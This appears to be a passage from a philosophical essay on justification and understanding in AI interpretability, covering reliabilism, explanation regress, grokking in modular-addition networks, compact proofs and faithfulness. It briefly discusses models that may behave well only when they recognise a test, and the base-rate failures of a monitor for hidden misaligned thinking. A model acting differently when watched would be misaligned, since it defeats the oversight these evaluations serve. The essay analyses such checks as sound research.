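Durán compares the two kinds of justification through the example of BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

Someone who favours transparency would point to the system's knowledge graph, which maps links between diseases, genes and drugs. It shows that baricitinib inhibits a protein that helps the virus enter cells, binds to another that affects how infectious some viruses are, and blocks two more, JAK1 and JAK2, that carry immune signals. The graph also gives reasons to rank several other drugs lower.

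A reliabilist would point out that the system's search technique has a good record on graphs of this kind, that physicians and chemists helped build the system, and that it incorporates accepted genetics and pharmacology. Favalli and colleagues then warned that blocking JAK1 and JAK2 could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes. Richardson's team largely accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and later laboratory tests supported the proposal.

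The two justifications overlap more than Durán's contrast suggests. The knowledge graph is the main example in the case for transparency, but Durán also counts it as an indicator of reliability because it builds accepted science into the algorithm. The laboratory tests don't clearly belong to either justification, since they were evidence about the drug. They would have supported baricitinib equally well if Richardson had picked it by tossing a coin, because the source of an answer matters much less when people can test the answer directly.

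### When reliability is not enough

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a person can be justified in believing an opaque model's output, and think that most people who use machine learning are reliabilists without knowing it. But they argue that some decisions based on such output also need moral justification, which a good success rate doesn't provide, because people must be able to contest the decision and somebody must be accountable for it. For example, some American courts use a system called COMPAS to score how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner with a high score may stay in prison longer, but can't give the model new information or point out extenuating circumstances.

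Their remedy is a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, largely agree. They imagine a reliable algorithm warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another, concerned about side effects, waits for symptoms. Both are putting safety first, so the prediction may be justified without determining when to treat the baby.

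So this is a limit on computational reliabilism that its defenders can accept. But the wrapper may not work without explanations. A prisoner who wants to contest a score needs to know what it depended on, and being told that the scores are usually right gives them nothing specific to contest. An inaccurate explanation would be worse, because the prisoner would spend the appeal contesting something that had not affected the score.

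The other main worry is that past success may be poor evidence of success in new conditions. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by looking for polarised light. This works well until they come across a pool of oil. Oil polarises light even more strongly than water does, so they land in it and get stuck.

A machine learning system can do well in one setting and poorly in another. Durán discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate for the data because doctors had been giving those patients different care. If a hospital sent patients with asthma home because of the prediction, they would lose the care that had made it accurate. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the United States by Durán's account, but in South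 Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Durán replies that reliability can be local, and that any claim of reliability is provisional. Durán's manuscript *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* defines reliability as the frequency of good outputs, but *Beyond transparency* redefines it as a tendency to produce them over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. The later definition is better, but it makes reliability harder to establish, because an algorithm's record covers only past cases. Humphreys makes the related objection that a few outrageous errors should count heavily against an algorithm even if they barely affect its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) responds by adding conditions meant to prevent such errors.

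Schmidt and Blatt offer more practical replies. They would require a higher rate of true beliefs when mistakes are more dangerous, and would have independent certifiers check systems for people who can't do so themselves. The certifiers would need a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, the design choices behind them and the problems its developers foresee. Citing Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), they argue that without some basic information about how a system works, nobody can tell what kinds of error to expect. Durán and Jongsma likewise end up treating transparency as one more indicator of reliability. This seems right, because deciding whether a track record carries over to new conditions requires knowing which differences matter, and that often depends on how the system works. Computational reliabilism therefore doesn't remove the need for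 trustworthy explanation methods.

### The regress

Many explanation methods are themselves opaque, which creates a problem for anyone who hopes to justify a network's outputs by explaining them. The argument goes as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing an output only if they can see what makes it likely to be right.
2. A large neural network is opaque, so nobody can see this by inspecting the network unaided.
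3. The person therefore needs an explanation method to make it visible.
4. An explanation is also an output, so the person must be justified in believing it too.
5. Many explanation methods are opaque learned models.

By the first premise, the person now needs a second method to explain the explanation method, and a third if the second is also a learned model. Durán and Jongsma make this argument about heatmaps and decision trees. They write that someone who uses one of these to look inside a black box gets a "very appealing visual output" but is not justified in believing that it shows what is going on inside.

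Durán and Jongsma's argument is less convincing for some heatmaps than for newer methods. Nobody can follow the whole calculation behind a gradient heatmap, but calculus guarantees that it measures the output's sensitivity to tiny changes in the pixels. That guarantee stops the regress, as long as the reader claims only sensitivity. No such theorem connects a label on a sparse autoencoder's feature, or a paragraph from a natural language autoencoder, to what the network is doing. The user of a natural language autoencoder also relies on two additional opaque models to learn about the original network.

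### Simple methods

One way to stop the regress is to reject the fifth premise and use only explanation methods that a person can survey. Cynthia Rudin makes a similar demand of the networks themselves, and would keep black boxes out of areas like medicine.

Some explanation methods are close to transparent. The arithmetic of Nguyen and colleagues' probe for test-like prompts is simple enough to explain to a teenager. But understanding every step doesn't tell you whether "test-like" is the right name for what the probe detects, and most of the doubt is about that label.

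*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly true to the model is typically NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. This doesn't rule out good approximations, or success in easy cases. But allowing only methods that people can survey would probably leave much of what large networks do unexplained.

### Giving reasons without seeing the machinery

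Another way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the first premise, as any thoroughgoing reliabilist would. Smart and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman that is similar to the chicken sexer. An expert bird-watcher knows a pink-spotted flycatcher on sight but couldn't describe the mental or neural processes behind the identification.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a related point in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). People routinely give reasons for their decisions without knowing how their own brains work. A loan officer can explain that she turned down an application because the applicant's income was too low, and nobody expects her to identify the neurons involved. It therefore seems unfair to insist that an AI system's decisions remain unexplained until someone has traced the computation.

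This is a good argument against equating an explanation with a description of the machinery, but it is less effective against the first premise. The loan officer can't see the neural process behind the decision but can cite the applicant's income, and a modest internalist asks for no more than that. To apply the comparison to a network, someone has to establish which facts were the network's reasons. The obvious ways to do that are to ask the network or to use an explanation method, and both raise the question of whether the answer can be trusted.

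People's explanations of their own choices can also be unreliable. The shoppers in the stocking study gave reasons for their choices but were often unaware of what had swayed them. People manage to rely on each other's reasons partly because they have learned over a lifetime when to believe them. Nobody has comparable experience with networks, although Oh notes that researchers have the compensating advantage of being able to examine a network's internal states systematically.

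### Evidence for the method

The remaining option is to trust an explanation method because of evidence from outside it, just as a cook trusts a thermometer after testing it in ice and boiling water. The user can keep the first premise if a good record counts as something that makes an output likely to be right, since they can see the record. They give up only the step from "the network is opaque" to "I need something that makes it visible".

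But evidence also needs a reliable source, so a chain of justification remains. Durán and Formanek say that each source of reliability must itself be reliable, and admit in a footnote that they can't say where the chain ends. In practice it can end in observations that don't depend on another opaque tool, such as seeing a network's answer change after an intervention. Such observations can be misleading, but an objection to relying on them at all would apply to evidence in general.

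If a track record can justify trust in an opaque explanation method, it can presumably justify trust in an opaque network too, so for many purposes the user doesn't need the explanation. A hospital that wants to know whether a network diagnoses skin cancer correctly should compare its diagnoses with biopsies. Explanation methods are worth using when the network's own record isn't enough, either because conditions have changed or because the question is about the network itself. For example, an engineer who suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test can't check this by counting how often it behaves well in tests.

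An explanation method's track record can stop justifying trust too, when the method is used on different data. Suppose a monitor for hidden misaligned thinking is right 95% of the time, both on transcripts that contain it and on transcripts that don't. Developers test it on equal numbers of each, and 95% of its alarms are correct. Then they run it on 10,000 transcripts from ordinary use, of which 20 contain such thinking. It catches 19 of them but raises 499 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 25 is correct. Although the monitor hasn't changed, forming beliefs by trusting its alarms was reliable in the test and is very unreliable in ordinary use.

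Whether an explanation leads to a reliable belief also depends on who reads it. Schmidt and Blatt describe a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice concludes that it is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses is more careful, so the same display can mislead one person and not the other. Similarly, whether an engineer forms a reliable belief from "the model believes it is being tested" depends on how they interpret "believes", since a record that supports a modest reading of the word may not support a stronger one.

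### Inside the network or inside the believer

Oh associates models that are interpretable by design, such as small decision trees, with internalism in epistemology, because people have direct access to the reasoning. Oh associates methods that explain a complicated model after the fact with externalism, because their value depends on whether they reliably connect the model's behaviour to the world.

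As a first approximation, the pairing explains why critics of after-the-fact methods keep asking to see more, while defenders keep talking about validation. But it confuses two meanings of "internal". Internalists care about what is accessible to the *believer*, whereas interpretable models expose what is inside the *model*. Suppose a decision tree replaced Wu and Zhang's network and printed "mouth curved more than so much, therefore criminal". A reader could follow every step and still have no good reason to believe the conclusion. A user who has studied an opaque tool's test results does have a reason, and can find it by reflection, even though it has nothing to do with the tool's inner workings. Most internalists should prefer this user's position to the reader's.

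Oh's defence of after-the-fact methods is also narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns models that help scientists study nature and sets generative models aside. In Oh's main example, Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue and used explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The explanations suggested that fat cells might lie closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed this. Their finding would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the networks. An engineer who is told that a language model suspects it is being tested has no comparable measurement to make outside the network, because the claim is about the network itself.

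## Understanding compared with knowing

A person can believe a true explanation, have good reasons to trust its source, and still understand very little. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) repeats a standard example in which a child is told that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but without any idea of how wiring starts fires, the child can't say how this one started or whether switching off the electricity at night would have prevented it. An engineer who reads "the model believes it is being tested" in an interpretability tool's output may be in the same position, even if the tool has an excellent record.

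### Kinds of understanding

Understanding-why means grasping why something happens well enough to say what would happen if conditions differed. An electrician who investigates a house fire has this understanding, and can tell the family which other rooms are at risk.

Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject, such as the French Revolution or a particular neural network. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, people understand a subject through a theory they are committed to. They understand the subject better the more they can do with the theory, the better the theory fits the facts, and the better their reasons for accepting it.

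Functional understanding means knowing what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. Most people understand their fridge this way. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) take the term from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. They think methods that ignore a model's internal design are better suited to providing this kind of understanding than any other kind.

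The two attention heads that complete "Marta" with "Kowalczyk" do so by continuing repeated text. Someone who knows only this understands the heads functionally. If they also know what each head contributes, they understand why the model wrote "Kowalczyk" and can predict that disabling the first head would stop the copying. They are still far from an objectual understanding of the model, since the heads are a tiny part of it.

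Understanding also comes in degrees, whereas most philosophers think knowledge does not. In Wei's example, "the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around" is enough for a child to count as understanding the Earth's orbit, but not enough in an astrophysics seminar. So whether an explanation gives understanding usually depends on how much understanding is needed.

### Understanding at second hand

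Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, treats understanding-why as a set of abilities. Let p be the fact that the house burned down and q the fact that the wiring was faulty. Someone who understands why p can:

- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
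- pick out q as the reason when told that p;
- pick out q′ as the reason when told that p′.

The abilities involving p′ and q′ are more demanding than the others. A child can memorise and repeat "it burned down because the wiring was faulty", but needs more than memory to recognise that a frayed lamp cord could start a fire.

Hills uses the list to argue that testimony (other people's word) can pass on knowledge without passing on understanding. If a reliable person says that q is the reason for p, a listener who believes them can come to know it, but believing it doesn't by itself give the listener the six abilities. Hills is mainly interested in ethics, where many people find it odd to adopt a moral view purely on someone else's say-so. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses several possible reasons for this, including that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make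 their own judgements.

One objection is that testimony often does produce understanding. An electrician who hears "faulty wiring" over the phone may understand at once why the fire started. Hills can reply that the electrician already had the relevant abilities and lacked only a fact. That seems right, but it leaves a more modest claim, that testimony doesn't give understanding to people who lack the background to use it.

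Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher, doubts that the abilities are special. On his view, they are the ordinary reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation, and the child simply knows less than the electrician. The child could learn the rest from testimony too, one fact at a time, such as that current heats a wire and that damaged insulation exposes it. This is plausible, although at some point the child has to put the facts together themselves.

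A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), accepts that understanding is valuable but denies that this is a reason to refuse testimony. Accepting a reliable person's word doesn't reduce anyone's understanding and may help them gain more, though it would be a mistake to stop there. The same applies to interpretability tools, whose outputs work much like testimony when the user can't check them. An engineer can reasonably accept a sentence the tool produces and treat it as the start of an investigation.

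### Does the explanation have to be true?

Suppose the family believes that faulty wiring caused the fire, and can explain in detail how such fires start, but a neighbour actually set fire to the house. Most people would say that the family doesn't understand why their house burned down. This is the main argument that understanding is factive, which means that nobody can understand something through a false explanation. Hills accepts this view for understanding-why.

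Catherine Elgin argues that understanding doesn't require true theories, because scientists seem to understand a great deal through theories they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes a gas that doesn't exist, one whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Yet students who learn the law understand better why a sealed can bursts in a fire, and the full truth about every molecule would only confuse them. Elgin calls such theories "true enough".

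Factivists have two main replies. Some allow falsehoods in an explanation as long as its central claims are true. Others, following Michael Strevens, read an idealisation as a true statement about what doesn't matter. A physicist who gives molecules no size is telling the student that their size makes almost no difference here. Elgin's supporters answer that idealisations are often central to a theory, and that physicists can't always remove them.

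Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same practice. Both sides can say that the ideal gas law helps because real gases behave almost as it predicts in the relevant conditions, and that the family's story about the wiring doesn't help because nothing like it happened. Any readable account of a large network leaves out nearly all of its arithmetic, so requiring complete truth would rule out understanding one. Elgin's view is more useful here, provided someone has checked where the simplification stops working.

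### Does the person have to grasp it?

Philosophers usually say that understanding requires a person to grasp a correct explanation, because an explanation in a manual that nobody has read gives nobody understanding. For Hills, grasping an explanation means having the relationship between a fact and the reason for it under one's control, so that one can work out what would follow if either were different.

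Critics object that "grasp" is a metaphor, and that once it is spelled out, it just means having more knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, defends a version of this view but still finds something distinctive in the mental act of grasping. Another difficulty is that people often understand things in groups. No single engineer can explain every part of an airliner, but it would be strange to say that nobody understands why airliners fly. Perhaps the manufacturer understands the aircraft in a looser sense. But if one person has to decide whether it is safe to take off, it matters what that person can work out.

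Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding can depend on luck. Suppose a broken tool prints a random label for a feature, the label happens to be correct, and an engineer uses it to make a string of good predictions. The engineer doesn't know that the label is correct, because it was correct only by chance. Grimm thinks luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* surveys arguments that understanding and luck are at least partly compatible. Even if those arguments are right, the engineer has no good reason to trust the tool's next label.

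### Do people know when they understand?

Linda Zagzebski holds that people can't understand something without being aware that they understand it, whereas they can know something without knowing that they do. This is somewhat plausible, because understanding involves seeing how things fit together, and it is hard to imagine someone seeing that without noticing. If Zagzebski is right, readers could check whether an explanation had given them understanding just by asking themselves.

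Grimm argues that understanding is no more transparent than knowledge, and there is good evidence that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002, in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards, gave another rating, and then read an expert's explanation.

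People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanation, and lower still after the difficult question. Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In comparison studies, the drop was smaller when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, and there was little or none for film plots or procedures such as cooking a dish. This doesn't fit the idea that hard tasks simply make people modest. The illusion was also stronger for devices with more visible parts, perhaps because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work.

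Many participants discovered that they didn't have much of a picture of something only when they tried to write it down. This is a problem even for the weaker claim Zagzebski could make, that people are aware of grasping their own picture, whether or not it is accurate. Interpretability tools show the parts of a network in diagrams and fluent paragraphs, so their readers are probably especially likely to overestimate their understanding. Before claiming to understand a network, they should try to explain it without looking at the tool's output, or predict what the network will do after a change.

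### A network that learned to add

Researchers have done this most thoroughly with a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting the other pairs right too, a delayed jump called grokking.

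Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotating. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, illustrate the method with an ordinary clock: a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In numbers, it works like this:

1. Put each number on a circle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
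2. Add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 on the clock.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 1 gets cos 0° = 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, get cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

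The right answer scores highest, but only by a small margin. With 113 numbers on the circle, its neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. Suppose a second clock face has 150° between one hour and the next. The right answer, 1, scores 1 on this face too, for a total of 2. The answer 2 scores −0.87, which brings its total to 0. The best wrong answers are now 3 and 11, with a total of 1 each. The trained network relied on five of the 56 possible circles, or frequencies.

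This account let Nanda and colleagues rebuild much of the network. A formula with five cosine terms, one for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for every possible answer to every sum. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's MLP with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and didn't change accuracy.

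The account also predicted the effects of damaging the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of those frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

They could also explain the sudden jump. They measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own at each stage of training, and found that the network built its rotation method gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with this method. But they had no way to predict when a jump would happen.

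Someone who has only heard that the network "uses rotations" has a true belief, which they may have learned from an expert. But they can't say why the network needs more than one circle, what would happen if it lost one, or what it would answer for 60 + 60. Someone who has followed the three steps knows that it will answer 7, because 120 wraps around to 7 on a circle of 113 numbers. Both people know that the network uses rotations, but only the second has most of the abilities on Hills's list.

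### How later work changed the account

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm. Later researchers have accepted the circles but disputed how the network combines the two numbers in step 2.

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks with a slightly different design take the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding the angles. On the clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, of 11 and 2, and of 5 and 8 all lie on one line through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and they call the original method the Clock.

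The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, but with three it got 91.4%. With the circles isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

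Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that networks do not learn different algorithms from the same data, despite earlier evidence that they could. They downloaded the models that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples of the two algorithms, and found nearly identical pizza-like discs in both. After comparing hundreds of newly trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Their networks added modulo 59, so this is only indirect evidence about the original network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that one general algorithm covers the different designs.

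An explanation can identify the right parts of a network but leave out how they work together. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, note that earlier work had identified what individual neurons do but hadn't fully explained how they combine. They trained a two-layer network of 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron worked on one frequency and gave a noisy answer. The neurons at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled out when the network added up their answers, as in a majority vote.

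Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked this way because researchers had analyzed them with mathematics suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. If the numbers are placed on the circle in order of their exponents, multiplication becomes rotation too.

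If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, and their result carries over to the network that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, the original account of step 2 was wrong. It still seems more natural to say that Nanda and colleagues understood the network well, and that people now understand it better, than to say they didn't understand how it adds, as a strict factivist would have to. They could rebuild most of the network and predict the effects of damage. But their word "fully" was premature, even though they had unusually strong evidence about one of the simplest networks anyone has studied. Claims to have understood a large language model deserve much more caution.

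### Measuring understanding with proofs

If understanding comes in degrees, it would help to be able to measure it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of a mathematical proof that the network is accurate. The idea is that someone who understands a network can prove this without checking every case.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 39, the 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 39 and vastly more than the others.

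The most obvious proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers, which requires no understanding of the network. The shorter proofs use facts about the mechanism to skip cases. For example, if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the researchers assume the worst case, so the guarantee still holds.

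| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees (average) | Calculations needed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ | about 2³⁰ |
| Use the network's separate pathways ("cubic") | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ | about 2¹⁴ |
| Use the fuller account of the mechanism ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | about 2²¹ | about 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the quantities that the explanation doesn't determine, so someone would still have to look them up in the network. The cubic proof needs about four million times less calculation than checking everything, and still guarantees 95% accuracy. The sub-cubic proof is about 16 times shorter again but guarantees much less, because the explanation behind it is only approximately true of the networks. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee.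 Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the simplified explanation more closely.

The top row of the table is an example of knowledge without understanding. Someone who runs the longest proof knows exactly how often the network is right, but not why. The other rows are harder to read as a measure of anyone's understanding, because a computer does the calculations and a person could run the short proof without following it. The length of a proof is therefore better evidence of the quality of the explanation behind it than of how well the person using it understands the network.

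The method's guarantee can also fall to almost nothing even when the network works well, because researchers have to assume that small unexplained errors always build up in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues tested only one-layer networks without MLPs, and say their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

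### Measuring explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect understanding with brevity. A good explanation compresses many observations into something short, from which a person could reproduce them or predict new ones. The rotation account does this by replacing a list of 12,769 answers with three steps and five frequencies. They add that compression isn't enough, since compressing a file into a zip doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

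They also distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as the network from one that matches its internal steps. They want the second kind, and they want researchers to believe a model's claims because of the content of the explanation, not merely because of a track record. This is almost the opposite of computational reliabilism. The goal is reasonable for people who study networks but demanding for everyone else, who may have to rely on the record of whoever produced the explanation.

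Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), is about how to choose between competing explanations. For example, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to other mathematical operations. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of task and reached a different explanation. Both seemed valid, but they were inconsistent with each other.

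Ayonrinde and Jaburi's answer is a list of explanatory virtues, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include:

- **Accuracy:** how probable the explanation makes the data that researchers already have.
- **Fruitfulness:** how well it predicts data that they didn't have when they wrote it.
- **Simplicity:** how few things it assumes, how short it is, or how short a program could generate it.
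- **Co-explanation:** how much better it accounts for the observations together than one at a time.
- **Being hard to vary:** whether any small change would make it worse.

They define most of these mathematically. For an explanation E to count as hard to vary, no small change to it may raise the value of

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Adding "except when the first number is 17" to the rotation account makes it more complex, so the change is an improvement only if it increases accuracy by enough to compensate. If the network treats 17 like any other number, the exception makes the account worse.

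The paper applies the list to four methods. Sorting inputs or activations into clusters simplifies the network but doesn't describe causes. Sparse autoencoders do fairly well on accuracy and simplicity, but researchers can keep adding features without much justification, so the results may be too easy to vary. Circuits describe causes, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have few general laws about them. The paper is most positive about compact proofs, since they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

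These features may not all be signs that an explanation is true. Training doesn't clearly favour mechanisms that people would find simple, and the majority vote that He and colleagues describe is less simple than the explanation it completes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the virtues can conflict and that researchers haven't settled how to measure simplicity. Ranking explanations by their virtues is still better than choosing whichever sounds best. But like proof length, the ranking assesses the explanation, and only questioning a particular reader can show whether they have understood it.

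### Understanding the world through a network

Scientists often want to understand the thing a network predicts, such as a disease, more than the network itself. It is tempting to think that a faithful explanation of an accurate network must tell them how that thing works. Oh and Jin argue that it doesn't. They write the situation as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the real phenomenon, h* is the network that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the network. Researchers check the link between f and h* by comparing the network's predictions with what actually happens, and the link between h* and g* by comparing the explanation with the network. Even perfect scores on both checks would not show that the network works the way the phenomenon does, because two things can produce the same results by different means.

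For example, one network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor would be badly wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

A network might also correctly predict what happens when doctors change the treatment, and it may then have captured something about causes. To find out, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the results of real changes in treatment. Oh and Jin list interventions on the phenomenon, established theory and findings from similar systems among the evidence that has to come from outside the chain.

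They therefore distinguish between using an explanation of a network to show how a phenomenon actually works and using it to suggest how the phenomenon might work. An explanation can't do the first on its own, and even a suggestion needs some outside reason to take it seriously, or a way to test it. Klein's team could test theirs in the diabetes study by measuring the tissue. This gap between explaining the network and explaining the phenomenon doesn't arise for an engineer who wants to know whether a language model represents its input as a possible test. The answer then depends only on whether g* is true of h*.

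## When an explanation is true of the network

An engineer who wants to know whether a language model treats its input as a test needs an explanation that is true of that model. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes the role that a part of the network plays. They call it plausible when it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused how convincing an explanation is to people with how accurately it describes the network's reasoning, or didn't say which one they were measuring. Suppose someone trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote, then uses it to explain a network's decisions. Its explanations will sound like ones people would give, but nothing in its training connects them to what the network did.

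Readers can't tell whether an explanation is true of the network by judging the explanation alone. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Nobody can write an answer key of correct explanations either, because it would record what people think the network *should* do.

A tool can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine one that highlights random nouns and verbs when the network's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the network more when the highlights looked sensible, so they would make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the network relied on. Better decisions are therefore evidence that an explanation method is useful, but not that its explanations are faithful.

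Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation that is simpler than the network leaves something out, so it will probably go wrong on some inputs. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input than keep proving that it isn't perfectly faithful. Researchers still take this approach, including in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

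### Why researchers intervene

People can't see whether an explanation is faithful, but they can often work out what would happen if it were. If a heatmap correctly marks the words that a decision depended on, deleting those words should change the decision, and deleting the others shouldn't. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such tests, which researchers call erasure.

As with the probe for test-like prompts, finding information in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it, so researchers also have to intervene inside the network. Networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments because a researcher can change one number, keep the input the same, and rerun the calculation as often as they like.

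There is also a philosophical reason to intervene. Williams and colleagues say that this branch of interpretability looks for what philosophers call mechanistic explanations, which identify parts and activities and show how their organisation produces a phenomenon. Such an explanation is valuable partly because people can learn from it how to change the phenomenon. Understanding why something happens also requires being able to say what would happen under different conditions, so an intervention tests the part of an explanation that matters most for understanding.

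The usual technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

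### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions to test a more detailed explanation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do this too, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence. They investigated as follows:

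1. They traced an attribution graph for the prompt.
2. They labelled the features in the graph and grouped those with related meanings.
3. They simplified the graph. "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, and "capital" features led to "say a capital" features. Both routes led to "say Austin".
4. They suppressed each group in Claude itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas".
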